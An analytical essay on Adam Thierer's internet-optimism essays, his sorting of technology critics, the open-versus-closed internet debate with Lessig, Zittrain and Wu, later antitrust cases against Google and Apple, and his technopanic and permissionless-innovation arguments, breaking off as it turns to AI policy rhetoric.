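# Adam Thierer's "Case for Internet Optimism" and His Classification of Technology Pessimists

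## The first essay: critics who doubted the internet's benefits

"The Case for Internet Optimism" is a two-part essay by Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation of new technology. Both parts appeared in *The Next Digital Decade*, a collection that Berin Szoka and Adam Marcus edited for TechFreedom, a Washington think tank. In *The Case for Internet Optimism, Part 1* (2010), Thierer divided pessimists about the internet into two groups, argued that both exaggerated, and set out a middle position he called "pragmatic optimism". The book's copyright date is 2010, but Thierer dated it 2011 when he announced the chapter on 31 January 2011 in a blog post also called *The Case for Internet Optimism, Part 1* (2011).

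Thierer has covered digital policy since 1991. He worked for the Adam Smith Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, according to his staff page, *Adam Thierer*, at the R Street Institute. When the book came out he was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, where he spent twelve years. In 2022 he moved to R Street, a Washington think tank. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a congressional bill in R Street's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Most of these organisations favour free markets and limited government, and his classification of critics comes from that tradition.

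### Two camps of pessimists

Thierer's classification began as a blog post, *Are You An Internet Optimist or Pessimist?*, which he published on the group blog Technology Liberation Front on 31 January 2010. The post was a rough draft, much of it in outline, for the opening chapter of a book he hoped to write on technological scepticism through history. Two years earlier he had noticed that new books on internet policy mostly fell into an optimistic group and a pessimistic one. The draft already contains his tables of optimists and pessimists, his verdict and the phrase "pragmatic optimism", but it describes only one kind of pessimist, while "The Case for Internet Optimism" describes two.

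Thierer calls the first camp Net Skeptics. They doubt that the internet, digital technology and abundant information have improved human life, and many of them are nostalgic for an earlier time. At the least, they want people to slow down and think, and a few recommend measures to limit the damage they see. His leading examples are the media critic Neil Postman, the writers Andrew Keen and Lee Siegel, and the novelist Mark Helprin. He also includes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the technology writer Nicholas Carr "to a lesser degree".

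Thierer uses the name "Net Lovers" for people who value the internet but fear for its future. He has in mind the law professors Lawrence Lessig, Jonathan Zittrain and Tim Wu, who worried that companies were replacing open systems with closed ones. He makes his detailed case against them in the second essay.

Thierer finds two traits in both camps. The critics take an elitist tone, as if everybody else fails to see what is happening, and they believe someone must intervene, whether themselves or wise people in government. Thierer thinks the first trait leads to the second, since people who believe the public is blind will want somebody to guide it. The connection is weak, because a critic can be condescending without asking for anything, and a legislator can act on a complaint without despising anyone. Tone also has no bearing on whether a complaint is true. Thierer's objection therefore rests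 mainly on the call for intervention, and for that he borrows from the writer Virginia Postrel.

Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* divides people by how they want the future to come about. Dynamists accept an undesigned future that emerges from millions of separate decisions, and they expect people to correct mistakes as they go. Defenders of stasis want control and predictability, which Postrel calls a "regulated, engineered world". Thierer places both camps of pessimists on the side of stasis, though he grants that the Net Lovers would recoil at the label. He also quotes the policy analyst Robert Atkinson, who in 2004 similarly distinguished "preservationists" from "modernizers".

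Thierer lists Postrel among the optimists, so the criteria he uses to classify writers come from one of the writers he is classifying. A more serious problem lies in one of the questions that separate her two types, whether mistakes are "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation". She treats the answer as a sign of outlook, but it also depends on the technology. Someone could trust trial and error with blogs but not with something whose failures nobody can undo.

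### Theuth, Thamus and the two columns

Thierer traces the dispute back to a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers the invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus and promises that it will improve memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He says that people who write things down will stop exercising their memories and will seem learned while remaining mostly ignorant. Thierer took the story from the opening of Postman's *Technopoly* and named his two columns after its characters. He lists seventeen books under "Theuthian Technophiles" and seventeen under "Thamusian Technophobes."

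The label fits Postman badly. Thierer quotes his remark that "it is better to err on the side of Thamusian skepticism" but omits the next sentence in Postman's *Technopoly* (1992), "But it is an error nonetheless." Postman had just argued that Thamus went wrong by seeing only the harm in writing, and that every technology is "both a burden and a blessing". He then defends the telephone and modern hygiene against Freud. Michael Sacasas, a critic of technology, noted this even-handedness in *Winners, Losers, and One-Eyed Prophets* (2019), on his blog The Frailest Thing. Postman was still a pessimist on balance, since he promises in his introduction to explain how technology became "a particularly dangerous enemy". But he held that new tools bring gains and losses together, and Thierer's middle position starts from the same view.

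A second table sets out what the columns disagree about. Some of the pairs, in paraphrase:

| Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|
| Personalized news serves each reader | Personalized news breaks up the public |
| Anonymity enlivens debate and helps whistleblowers | Anonymity debases culture and removes accountability |
| Abundant information opens new ways to learn | Too much information harms learning and reading |
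| Amateur creativity is welcome | Professional work is superior |
| Open systems of production are important | Proprietary systems of production are important |

The last pair shows that the table covers only the dispute with the Net Skeptics. Lessig values open systems, which would put him in the left-hand column, but Thierer counts him as a pessimist in the introduction.

Thierer reduces the rest to two disputes. The first concerns experts and amateurs. Keen and Siegel feared that amateur writing would drown out professional journalism and art, and Keen suggested that society "re-create media scarcity". Wikipedia was the test case, praised in the optimists' books and condemned in the pessimists'. Carr and Lanier objected that users work without pay while the sites' owners collect the profit, which Carr called digital sharecropping. The optimists replied that cheap tools let far more people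 take part and that new business models would support good work. They also argued, in the words of the internet scholar Clay Shirky, that amateurs "aren't just pint-sized professionals" but often do things for reasons that pay would undermine.

Thierer mostly sides with the optimists here. He argues that more amateur work need not mean less professional work, and that most bloggers build on reporting from established outlets. He answers the sharecropping complaint by saying that users get valuable services in return, most of them free. This shows that users gain from the exchange, but Carr and Lanier were asking how the two sides divide the gains. Thierer's only response to that question is that this is a new kind of exchange and people are adjusting to it.

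The second dispute concerns personalization. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the former director of the MIT Media Lab, imagined the Daily Me, a newspaper printed "in an edition of one". Optimists such as the economist Tyler Cowen thought readers would manage the flood of information because their filters were improving as fast as the supply grew. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued instead, in *Republic.com* (2001), that citizens who choose everything they read will meet only people like themselves, drift towards extremes and lose the common experience on which democratic deliberation depends. Thierer calls such fears overblown. He says that extremists always existed and that the internet gives everybody else a means of answering them. He also argues that totalitarian movements usually rose by capturing a few central media outlets, and that scattered media are harder to capture.

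### Pragmatic optimism

Thierer concludes that the optimists "generally have the better of the argument", because abundant information is better than the scarcity that preceded it. But he worries about who will pay for investigative reporting if large newspapers fail. He also agrees that trusted experts and intermediaries are losing authority, that children need new skills, and that individuals should limit the place of technology in their own lives. He cites two authors he lists as pessimists, William Powers and John Freeman, as models of constructive criticism because they give readers practical advice on living with the new tools.

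Thierer also criticizes other optimists. He says that amateurs could not assemble the equivalent of *The New York Times* every day, and that some optimists excuse plain piracy as "remix culture". He doubts Shirky's hopes for politics and agrees with the writer Evgeny Morozov that the internet will not improve democracy automatically. He is most critical of people who long for the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human control, and he considers that longing utopian. He also calls it "silly, even dangerous" to describe technology as an autonomous force with wants of its own, as Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had done.

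Pragmatic optimism, as an argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. The internet and digital technology do more good than harm, and abundant information is better than scarce information.
2. The harms are nevertheless real, and some of what the old order provided is worth keeping.
3. People adapt well. They have absorbed larger technological changes than this one.
4. Stopping or slowing the change would be nearly impossible, and the attempt would sacrifice both benefits and freedom.
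5. Freedom to experiment is valuable in itself, even when some of the results are bad.
6. People should therefore accept the change and reduce its harms through education, self-restraint and voluntary effort, without coercion by government.

Thierer describes his bottom line as "a simple cost-benefit calculus". Evidence could overturn his premises about net benefit and adaptation, but not his premise about freedom, which he supports with a passage in which Shirky says that freedom is right for society whatever the sum of its effects. Anyone who accepts Shirky's view has little need of the calculus. Other readers may ask why government should never respond to a harm that Thierer admits is real. Even if the internet's benefits outweigh its harms overall, a particular rule, on privacy or piracy for instance, might increase the net benefit.

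### A test: ideological segregation online

Thierer relies on other people's books for most of his claims, but on personalization he cites data from *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010), by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, then at the University of Chicago. They asked how much American liberals and conservatives get their news from different sources, and whether the internet separates them more than older media and daily life do.

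For the internet, they used 2009 audience figures for 119 news and opinion sites from comScore, a firm that tracks web use. Data on the politics of each site's visitors came from a survey of about 12,000 members of comScore's panel. Data on newspapers, magazines and television came from 51,354 respondents to a consumer survey. For personal contacts, they used the 2006 General Social Survey, in which 1,347 respondents estimated how many strong liberals and conservatives they knew in their families, workplaces and elsewhere.

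Their measure, the isolation index, comes from research on racial segregation. For each outlet they calculated the conservative share of its audience, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. The index is then a subtraction:

*isolation = average conservative share at outlets that conservatives visit − average conservative share at outlets that liberals visit*

The index is 0 if both groups read only the same site and 100 if they never share a site. On the internet, the two averages were 60.6 and 53.1 per cent, so the index was 7.5 percentage points.

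| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| **Internet news** | **7.5** |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Voluntary associations | 14.5 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

These figures weaken Sunstein's argument. He had expected streets and workplaces to supply the chance encounters that the internet would take away, but people's own contacts turned out to be far more one-sided than their online news. The four largest sites, all with fairly mixed audiences, drew more than half of all visits. Visitors to extreme sites usually read other things too. For example, people who went to Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than typical online news readers to have visited *The New York Times* site. The economists also did not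 find that online segregation had grown since 2004, although they urged caution about that result because they had to infer people's politics in the earlier years from donations in their postcode.

Thierer quotes the finding about growth accurately, but he then goes further than the study supports, saying that the internet "has encouraged more ideological integration" and is "driving us to experience new, unanticipated viewpoints". Internet news was more segregated than every other medium in the study's table except national newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that if the internet vanished and people used other media as before, segregation across all news would fall from 4.9 to 3.8. In Gentzkow's revised figures, magazines are at 4.7, local newspapers are at 4.8, and overall segregation still falls, from 5.1 to 4.1. The two economists also warned that their data could not show how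 people turn what they read into beliefs. Thierer's stronger wording is closer to a newspaper column he quotes in a footnote, in which David Brooks pictured internet users as roaming adventurers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro kept their conclusions in the published version, *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. But their data cover visits to news sites in 2009, and they left Twitter out of their list because it did not produce news itself. Later researchers studied social networks. In *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, Tucker and Nagler (2025) linked voter files covering 180 million Americans to Twitter accounts and measured how isolated each matched user was among fellow partisans, both online and at home. They argue that people who blame social media for echo chambers overlook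 how segregated American life already is offline. This strengthens Thierer's comparison with life offline, which the 2010 study had also supported, but it does not support his claim that the internet pushes people towards unfamiliar views.

### Objections to the two columns

Thierer acknowledged in the chapter that his two columns were a "very binary treatment" that could not capture the range of opinion within each, but he kept them because he found them helpful. He had to defend them in December 2011, after publishing a cheerful column in *Forbes* on ten things that children would never have to worry about again, such as typing classes and trips to the video shop. He announced the column in *Counting Our Tech Blessings* (2011), on the Technology Liberation Front. Sacasas and another writer, Maria Andersen, each answered him item by item.

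Sacasas's reply, *10 Things Our Kids Will Never Experience Thanks to the Information Revolution* (2011), on The Frailest Thing, lists what people lost as technology removed each nuisance. He argued that writing cheques taught people that money runs out and that waiting for letters taught them patience. Across his list, he noticed that digital tools shorten the gap between wanting something and having it, and that satisfaction shrinks with the gap. He did not call for bans or regulation. He placed himself in the same "pragmatic middle" as Thierer, though on its gloomier side, so Thierer's classification put two men with a real disagreement in the same category.

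In *Information Revolutions & Cultural / Economic Tradeoffs* (2011), published on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer admitted that his labels were "overly simplistic" and that his column had been "in full-blown pollyanna mode". He even conceded that Thamus had been partly right, because writing did weaken memory. He then asked critics whether the benefits of technological change don't generally outweigh its drawbacks, and what they propose to do if they doubt it. He complained that Postman, Siegel, Keen and Lanier are excellent at criticizing but very bad at offering solutions, perhaps because they are afraid to admit that they would like to return to the past.

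Thierer can fairly ask critics for a remedy, but a diagnosis can be correct without one, and he offers no evidence for his guess about hidden motives. His complaint that the critics offer no remedy is also hard to reconcile with the chapter, where he says the pessimists are united by their demand that someone intervene. Some of them may want intervention without being able to say what kind. Those who want none lack one of the two traits he uses to define the group.

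In the same reply, Thierer calls himself a "soft" technological determinist, meaning he thinks technology and human choice shape events together. He adds that nobody can put "the digital genie back in the bottle". This is milder than Kelly's talk of technology with a will of its own, which Thierer had called dangerous, but it is still partly determinist, and his case against restrictions depends on that. If societies can slow or redirect a technology, the claim that resistance is futile is much weaker.

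Sacasas and Thierer took up the argument again in 2014, when Thierer answered Sacasas's advice for people who write about technology with *A Short Response to Michael Sacasas on Advice for Tech Writers*, on the Technology Liberation Front. Thierer wanted more study of how people and institutions learn to cope with disruption. In *A Reply to Adam Thierer*, on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas agreed that the subject deserved research but raised a moral difficulty. People may learn from a tragedy, yet nobody should choose one for others. Accepting a risk is different from imposing it, especially when those who bear the harm stand to gain the least. Postman had made a related point in *Technopoly*, writing that new technologies produce winners and losers and that the winners urge the losers to be enthusiastic. I think this is a harder objection to pragmatic optimism than any complaint about labels,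 since neither a net benefit nor a record of successful adaptation explains why the losers should have borne the harm.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, rejects the scale from optimism to pessimism in *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*. He does not mention Thierer. Drawing on a 2005 essay by the media historian James Carey, he argues that pragmatism is a different line of inquiry, and he mocks the kind that only means being neither too hopeful nor too gloomy. A pragmatist in his sense asks what a technology can actually do, how existing money and power will shape its use, and who can change its course. He says optimism as a creed hinders this inquiry because people who assume that things will improve stop asking these questions.

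Thierer's appeal to "the Aristotelian mean" between two extremes is open to this criticism. But he asks the critics what they propose to do, which is very close to Karpf's question about who can change a technology's course. They differ over which answers they will consider. Karpf counts taxes and regulation among the ordinary tools, while Thierer sets government aside in his chapter before examining any particular harm.

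## The second essay: fears that the open internet would close

In *The Case for Internet Optimism, Part 2* (2010), Thierer turns to the Net Lovers and their fear that the open internet is closing. *Wired* had just run a cover story called "The Web is Dead", and *The Economist* was warning of new walls around the web. Thierer traces the fear to three books that he treats as a trilogy: Lessig's *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Zittrain's *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* (2008) and Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010). He calls people who share this view "Openness Evangelicals".

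### What Lessig, Zittrain and Wu argued

Lessig's premise is that law, social norms, markets and the design of people's surroundings all limit what they can do. On the internet, that design is software, or code. "Left to itself," he wrote in *Code*, "cyberspace will become a perfect tool of control." He explained the mechanism again in *Continuing the Work of Code*, his first reply in an exchange marking the book's tenth anniversary in Cato Unbound (2009), an online journal of the Cato Institute. Companies build identification and tracking into the network to learn who their customers are and what they do, and governments can then use the same tools. Even weak controls are enough for most users, whom Lessig compares to cows contained by a thin wire fence.

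Zittrain calls a technology generative when people other than its maker can build new things on it, including ones the maker neither approved nor foresaw. The internet is generative, and so is a personal computer that runs any program. He contrasts these with "tethered" appliances, such as the iPhone or the TiVo video recorder, which the maker still controls after the sale. Zittrain feared that generative technology would undermine itself, because anybody can write a virus for an open machine and frightened users will move to safer devices. In *How to Get What We All Want*, also for Cato Unbound, he wrote that people's data and relationships next pile up on the new platforms until leaving is hard, and governments then require the owners to adapt the platforms for surveillance and control.

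In Wu's account, the telephone, radio and film industries all began open and ended under a monopoly or a cartel, and he thought the same might happen to the internet. He called Google "the Internet's switch" because it influences who reaches whom, and he pointed out that Apple could veto any program on its devices.

In *Problems with the Lessig-Zittrain-Wu Thesis*, on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer condenses all this into the claim that an unregulated private internet will lead to "perfect control". This summary is too compressed, because Lessig was mainly predicting that users would become easier to identify and regulate, while Wu was predicting concentrated ownership. A monopoly can collapse while tracking spreads, so evidence against one prediction may not count against the other.

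### Thierer's objections

Thierer accepts openness as a good general principle. His objections are these:

1. The critics greatly exaggerate its decline.
2. Digital markets should be free to evolve, even if some closed products survive or thrive.
3. A campaign for openness is much more likely to end in government control of the internet than an unregulated market is to end in perfect private control.

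Thierer argues that openness is a matter of degree. Apple restricts what people can install on an iPhone, but the phone has a web browser and runs programs by many independent developers. He cites the law professors James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm, who observe that restricting one layer of a system can give people more freedom in another. Fixed circuit boards, for example, made computers cheap enough for ordinary people to experiment with software. Thierer also denies that there was a golden age of openness. The early internet was open mainly to academics and the American military, and many people first got online through AOL, which offered a guided, enclosed version of the internet.

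On the second point, he says many people want simple devices that work, and he asks what entitles the critics to call that choice irrational. He adds that public anger quickly corrects companies that overreach, and gives five examples. But in three of them, the companies faced legal pressure as well as criticism from bloggers. The news stories he cites for those three concern a class action against Facebook, a complaint about Google to the Federal Trade Commission and a lawsuit that Amazon settled.

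Thierer concedes that the best argument against closed devices is that officials can more easily control a device if its maker already controls it. He proposes restraining officials by tightening the law on government access to private data and keeping Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what users post. These measures may help Americans, but they would do little about Zittrain's example of Thailand, where YouTube helped keep videos mocking the king from Thai viewers to end a national block on the site.

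Thierer's underlying criticism is that the three professors judge markets from a "static, snapshot view," assuming that today's dominant firms will stay dominant. He connects this with Postrel's stasis mentality and with the economist Israel Kirzner, who warned against forecasting from today's expectations when entrepreneurs still have discoveries to make. The criticism applies to anyone who simply extends the present, but it fits Wu less well because he argued from a century of industrial history.

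### AOL, unlocked phones, Android and Internet Explorer

Thierer's main example is AOL. It had 25 million subscribers paying about $20 a month when it announced its merger with the media company Time Warner, and some commentators predicted that the combined company would become a corporate Big Brother. By April 2002 the company had reported a loss of $54 billion, and by January 2003 losses had reached $99 billion. Time Warner dropped AOL from its name that year and spun it off in 2009.

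AOL's collapse is good evidence against the specific fear that its enclosed model would become the norm. Its losses are weaker evidence about users than they seem, because they were mostly write-downs of the inflated value recorded for AOL in the merger. AOL is also only one firm, and Thierer chose it after it had failed, so its collapse cannot show that dominance is generally temporary. To show that, he would need to list dominant firms in advance, then count how many fell and how long they took.

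He and Adam Marcus, one of the book's editors, also compiled from news reports how long hackers needed to unlock new devices, so that owners could install what they liked:

| Device | Days until unlocked |
|---|---|
| First iPhone | 10 |
| First iPod Touch | 35 |
| iPhone 3G | 8 |
| iPhone 3GS | 1 |
| iPhone 4 | 38 |
| iPad | 1 |
| T-Mobile G1, the first Android phone | 13 |
| Palm Pre | 8 |

The median is nine days, so skilled people could get around the restrictions quickly. The table doesn't show how many owners did so, and Thierer admits that unlocking could ruin the phone and usually voided the warranty. Lessig had already responded to this kind of evidence on Cato Unbound, arguing that most people live "as the code permits" whether or not hackers crack the iPhone. Zittrain called it "small solace" that experts could avoid the closed platforms if they could not bring everyone else along.

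Android, Google's operating system for phones, is stronger evidence because ordinary buyers chose it. Three years after its launch, it carried a quarter of mobile web traffic, according to a figure Thierer quotes, and it was taking market share from Apple, so a more open system could evidently compete with a closed one. But Zittrain worried that Google could later tighten its control, and sales growth does not rule that out. Thierer replied that Google would have no business reason to shut out the developers it depended on. This is a fair reason to doubt that Google would close Android completely, but a company can still dictate terms to its developers without losing them.

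His last case is Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which critics in the late 1990s expected to dominate web browsing indefinitely. By 2010 its share had dropped to about half and was still falling as Firefox and Google's Chrome gained users. But the US government had sued Microsoft in 1998, partly over its treatment of a rival browser, and won a finding of illegal monopolization that an appeals court upheld in 2001. European regulators later made Microsoft offer Windows users a choice of browsers. It is therefore unclear how much of Explorer's decline was due to competition and how much to antitrust law.

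### Technological agnosticism

Thierer concludes that nobody should treat openness as sacred. He favors "technological agnosticism", which means staying neutral between open and closed systems and letting companies experiment with both. He thinks markets need only be "competitive enough" compared with regulated ones, and he expects voluntary responses to correct failures faster than government can.

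Thierer is neutral about products but has a firm preference about remedies. His neutrality is also hard to reconcile with his forecasts. He says change in these markets is "utterly unpredictable", yet he also says that things are getting more open all the time and that there are "few reasons to believe" today's walled gardens will end differently from AOL's. If nobody can predict these markets, that counts against confident optimism as well as confident pessimism. A consistent agnostic would wait and see, and would need some idea of what evidence should end the wait.

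### Lessig's answer about failed predictions

Thierer had argued much of this case a year earlier in *Code, Pessimism, and the Illusion of "Perfect Control"* (2009), his essay for the Cato Unbound exchange. Lessig had worried about AOL, software locks that would give copyright holders more protection than the law did, and digital certificates that would end anonymity. Ten years later, AOL was a failure, piracy was rampant and anonymity was still normal online. Thierer wrote that he generally had "history" on his side.

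In his reply, Lessig concedes the point about certificates but maintains that his general prediction came true by other means, because companies had built cheap tools for inspecting traffic, locating users and tracking them with cookies. A French court had relied on such location technology when it ordered Yahoo to filter its auctions. Lessig says activists had proved the darker predictions wrong "so far". He asks readers to imagine the decade without the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Free Software Foundation and similar groups, and says *Code* had argued that their work was necessary.

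The reply matters because Lessig predicted what would happen if cyberspace was left to itself, and people did not leave it to itself. A predicted harm may fail to appear either because the warning was wrong or because it was right and people acted on it, and the absence of the harm is not enough to tell which. Anyone who argues from a record of failed predictions has to show, for each one, that people did little in response or that what they did made no difference.

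The same reasoning could excuse any false alarm, however, so the person who gave the warning also needs to show who acted, what they did and how it changed the result. Lessig names organizations but doesn't show what they did or how it changed the result. His answer is plausible for copy protection, which campaigners fought, though piracy and the record companies' own interests also played a part. It is weak for AOL, whose customers could use the whole web instead. If regulators never take over the internet, Thierer could likewise defend his warning about government by crediting the people who resisted them.

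Thierer's name for Lessig's school, "cyber-collectivist", describes Lessig poorly, because the two men were closer on principle than the term implies. In *Code and Common Causes* (2009), Lessig accepted a strong presumption that markets fix problems with code better than government does. He denied only that this is always true. He gave spam as a possible exception, since a better law might have spared everyone crude filters that also block legitimate mail. He thought any remaining disagreement was about particular cases.

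### The record by 2026

In the sixteen years since the essay, American courts have examined several of the companies that worried Wu and Zittrain. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The agreements that made it the exclusive default search engine were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. MediaPost reported in *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* that Google says it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the best product.

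Mehta's remedies were mild. He ordered Google to share data with rivals but did not force it to sell Chrome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Both sides appealed. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, the government asks for a ban on default payments. The court had not yet scheduled argument at that point. The parties had asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

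In a separate case over advertising tools, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) expresses disappointment with her decision. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which had backed the government, but he grants that Google first captured search by making a better tool.

The app-store cases are more mixed. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, won a verdict that Google had run Android's app store as an illegal monopoly, and an appeals court upheld it in July 2025. Google and Epic agreed on new store practices in March 2026. Epic failed in 2021 to prove that Apple had a monopoly, but the judge ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court* (2026) follows the dispute from there. Apple allowed the links in 2024 but charged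 up to 27 per cent on purchases made through them. The judge found Apple in contempt in April 2025 and barred the fee. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but allowed a fee based on costs. Apple has proposed rates of up to 15 per cent and collects nothing until the judge approves one. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. It will decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order, not whether Apple is a monopolist.

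Thierer was right that no "kill switch" would end independent software, and his account of open and closed systems growing side by side has held up well. He was wrong to expect the new walled gardens to decline as AOL had. Apple still controls its app store. Google, which he cited as only the latest company to be seen as a villain, kept its dominance in search, and a court ruled that it had done so illegally. The government also wanted Google to sell Chrome, which he had used as an example of competition. The ruling supports Wu's view that dominance can last, but it does not establish "perfect control". Zittrain's fear about governments also has some support, since Apple removed censorship-evasion apps from its Chinese store in 2017 because Chinese rules required it.

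Wu is still making his case, and the complaint has widened. In 2026 he and the writer Cory Doctorow appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, in the episode "We Didn't Ask for This Internet". In a hostile response, *The Myth of the Unwanted Internet*, Morris (2026) says their charges included surveillance, manipulation, fraud and the squeezing of creators. Morris answers much as Thierer did in 2010. He argues that users chose this internet through their behaviour, and that entrepreneurs solved its problems of trust with encryption, eBay's ratings and tests that detect bots. Those defences often depend on user data, so he thinks critics who see data collection only as exploitation overlook what it makes possible. He also asks what better internet the critics believe somebody prevented.

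His examples show that private firms can solve hard public problems and that some data collection protects users, but they do not justify all data collection. The argument from users' choices is weaker where a company has paid to shape the choice, as Google did with its default agreements. Mehta's ruling also suggests a partial answer to Morris's question about the alternative, which is that the internet would be much the same but with more room for rival search engines.

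## From internet critics to AI camps, 2012 to 2025

Thierer's 2010 essays sorted critics by what they feared for the internet. He next tried to explain why people fear new technology so often, and what governments should do while its effects are still unknown, in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), an article for a Minnesota law journal.

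### Technopanics and their causes

Thierer defines a technopanic as "an intense public, political, and academic response" to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. He adapted the idea from sociologists who study moral panics, in which part of a society comes to see other people's behaviour as a danger to everyone. In a true panic, he says, people demonize a technology and then try to control it. They rely mainly on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for elites' attempts to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

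Thierer uses the example of the argument that violent video games make children violent, so children should not play them. He answers that researchers still dispute the link, that a child's family and mental state also matter, that children react differently, and that parents can screen games or discuss them without a ban. These objections suggest good questions to ask about any warning, whatever the motives of the person giving it.

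He then gives six reasons why alarm spreads:

- Adults worry too much about the young and forget that they survived similar scares themselves.
- People remember the past as better than it was.
- Bad news attracts readers and viewers.
- Advocacy groups raise money by exaggerating threats, and companies use fear to sell products or burden competitors.
- Academics and intellectuals look down on what the public enjoys.
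- People overestimate how much media influence others compared with themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

In 2010 Thierer defined a pessimist by two traits, one of which was an elitist tone. Here he treats that tone as one of six causes, which is more plausible, though none of the six bears on whether an alarm is true. The list is also lopsided. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon's claim that nobody has as great a stake in good news about natural resources as interest groups have in bad news, but companies that sell technology do have as great a stake in good news about their products.

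His record of past scares is better evidence. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates wanted to ban it from matching advertisements to the text of emails. Lawmakers did not act, and about 425 million people were using the service by mid-2012. The difficulty Lessig raised about failed predictions does not apply here, because no new law produced the outcome. The case shows that users accepted the matched advertisements in exchange for the service, but not that the privacy they gave up was worthless.

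### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

More broadly, the article argues against the precautionary principle. Under this principle, as Thierer defines it, the law keeps people from using a new technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. The journalist Ronald Bailey summarized this as "anything new is guilty until proven innocent". Thierer's alternative is permissionless innovation, under which people may try new things without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear. The term became the title of his 2014 book.

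Thierer makes two main arguments against precaution. The first, from Sunstein, is that nobody can prove the absence of harm, so a strict burden of proof would block everything. The second, from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is that societies become safer by making mistakes and correcting them, and a society that stops experimenting keeps its old hazards. Wildavsky contrasted this process of trial and error with "trial without error".

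Both arguments work well against the strict version of the principle, but few regulators apply it. Sunstein himself wrote that a rational system of regulation "certainly takes precautions". Thierer allows for this by describing four possible responses to risk:

1. **Prohibition** bans the technology.
2. **Anticipatory regulation** limits it in advance, for example through licences.
3. **Resiliency** prepares people through education, labelling and better tools.
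4. **Adaptation** leaves them to learn from experience.

Thierer says societies adapt to hammers even though hammers sometimes kill people. But most governments ban private ownership of uranium because it could cause unbearable destruction, and he accepts that prohibition may be right in that case. He thinks most real disputes are between anticipatory regulation and resiliency.

The uranium exception makes permissionless innovation a presumption that a sufficiently terrible risk can override, but Thierer gives no test for deciding which technologies are like uranium. People cannot learn one from experience if the first serious error would leave no chance to correct it.

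By this stage he had moved from describing critics to giving a general reason for rejecting most intervention in advance, whichever camp proposed it. In 2015, on the Technology Liberation Front, he praised a speech by Maureen Ohlhausen, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, that shows how this approach might work in law. She wanted regulators to act against actual harm to consumers after it occurs, because they know too little to write detailed rules for a changing industry.

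### A new label and a better pair of extremes

Thierer also changed what he called his own side. In a 2019 post for the blog's fifteenth anniversary, he described its contributors as "rational optimists", a phrase from the writer Matt Ridley, or as dynamists in Postrel's sense. He wrote that rational optimists base their hopes on facts and history, and admire entrepreneurs without worshipping them.

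The rest of the creed is the same as the pragmatic optimism of 2010. The new name puts more emphasis on the historical record, so the limits of that record matter more. Two centuries of mostly beneficial inventions are a good reason to expect the next ordinary invention to be beneficial, but they are a weaker guide to an invention that critics think is different in kind.

Thierer had already admitted that his two columns were too simple. In *Muddling Through*, a 2014 post on the same blog, he said that the science writer Joel Garreau had found a much better division in *Radical Evolution* (2005). Garreau contrasts a "Heaven" scenario, in which technology conquers disease and poverty, with a "Hell" scenario, in which it threatens humanity with extinction. These scenarios concern the fate of the species rather than of journalism or culture. They closely resemble the two outer camps that Thierer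 later used for AI, which suggests a link but does not prove one.

### The AI technopanic

Thierer applied his diagnosis to AI early. He published *The Growing AI Technopanic* on Medium in April 2017 and *How Science Fiction Dystopianism Shapes the Debate over AI & Robotics* in July 2022, both before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the best-known warnings of 2023. This can be read as foresight, but it also means that he chose the label "technopanic" before he could have examined those warnings.

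The fullest statement came in May 2024 from Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer for the Abundance Institute, where Taylor Barkley is director of public policy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic. The three concede that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. They object to rhetoric meant to terrify the public, and they list four signs of it:

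- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings
- calls for sweeping controls, perhaps with surveillance or military force
- silence about the costs of those controls

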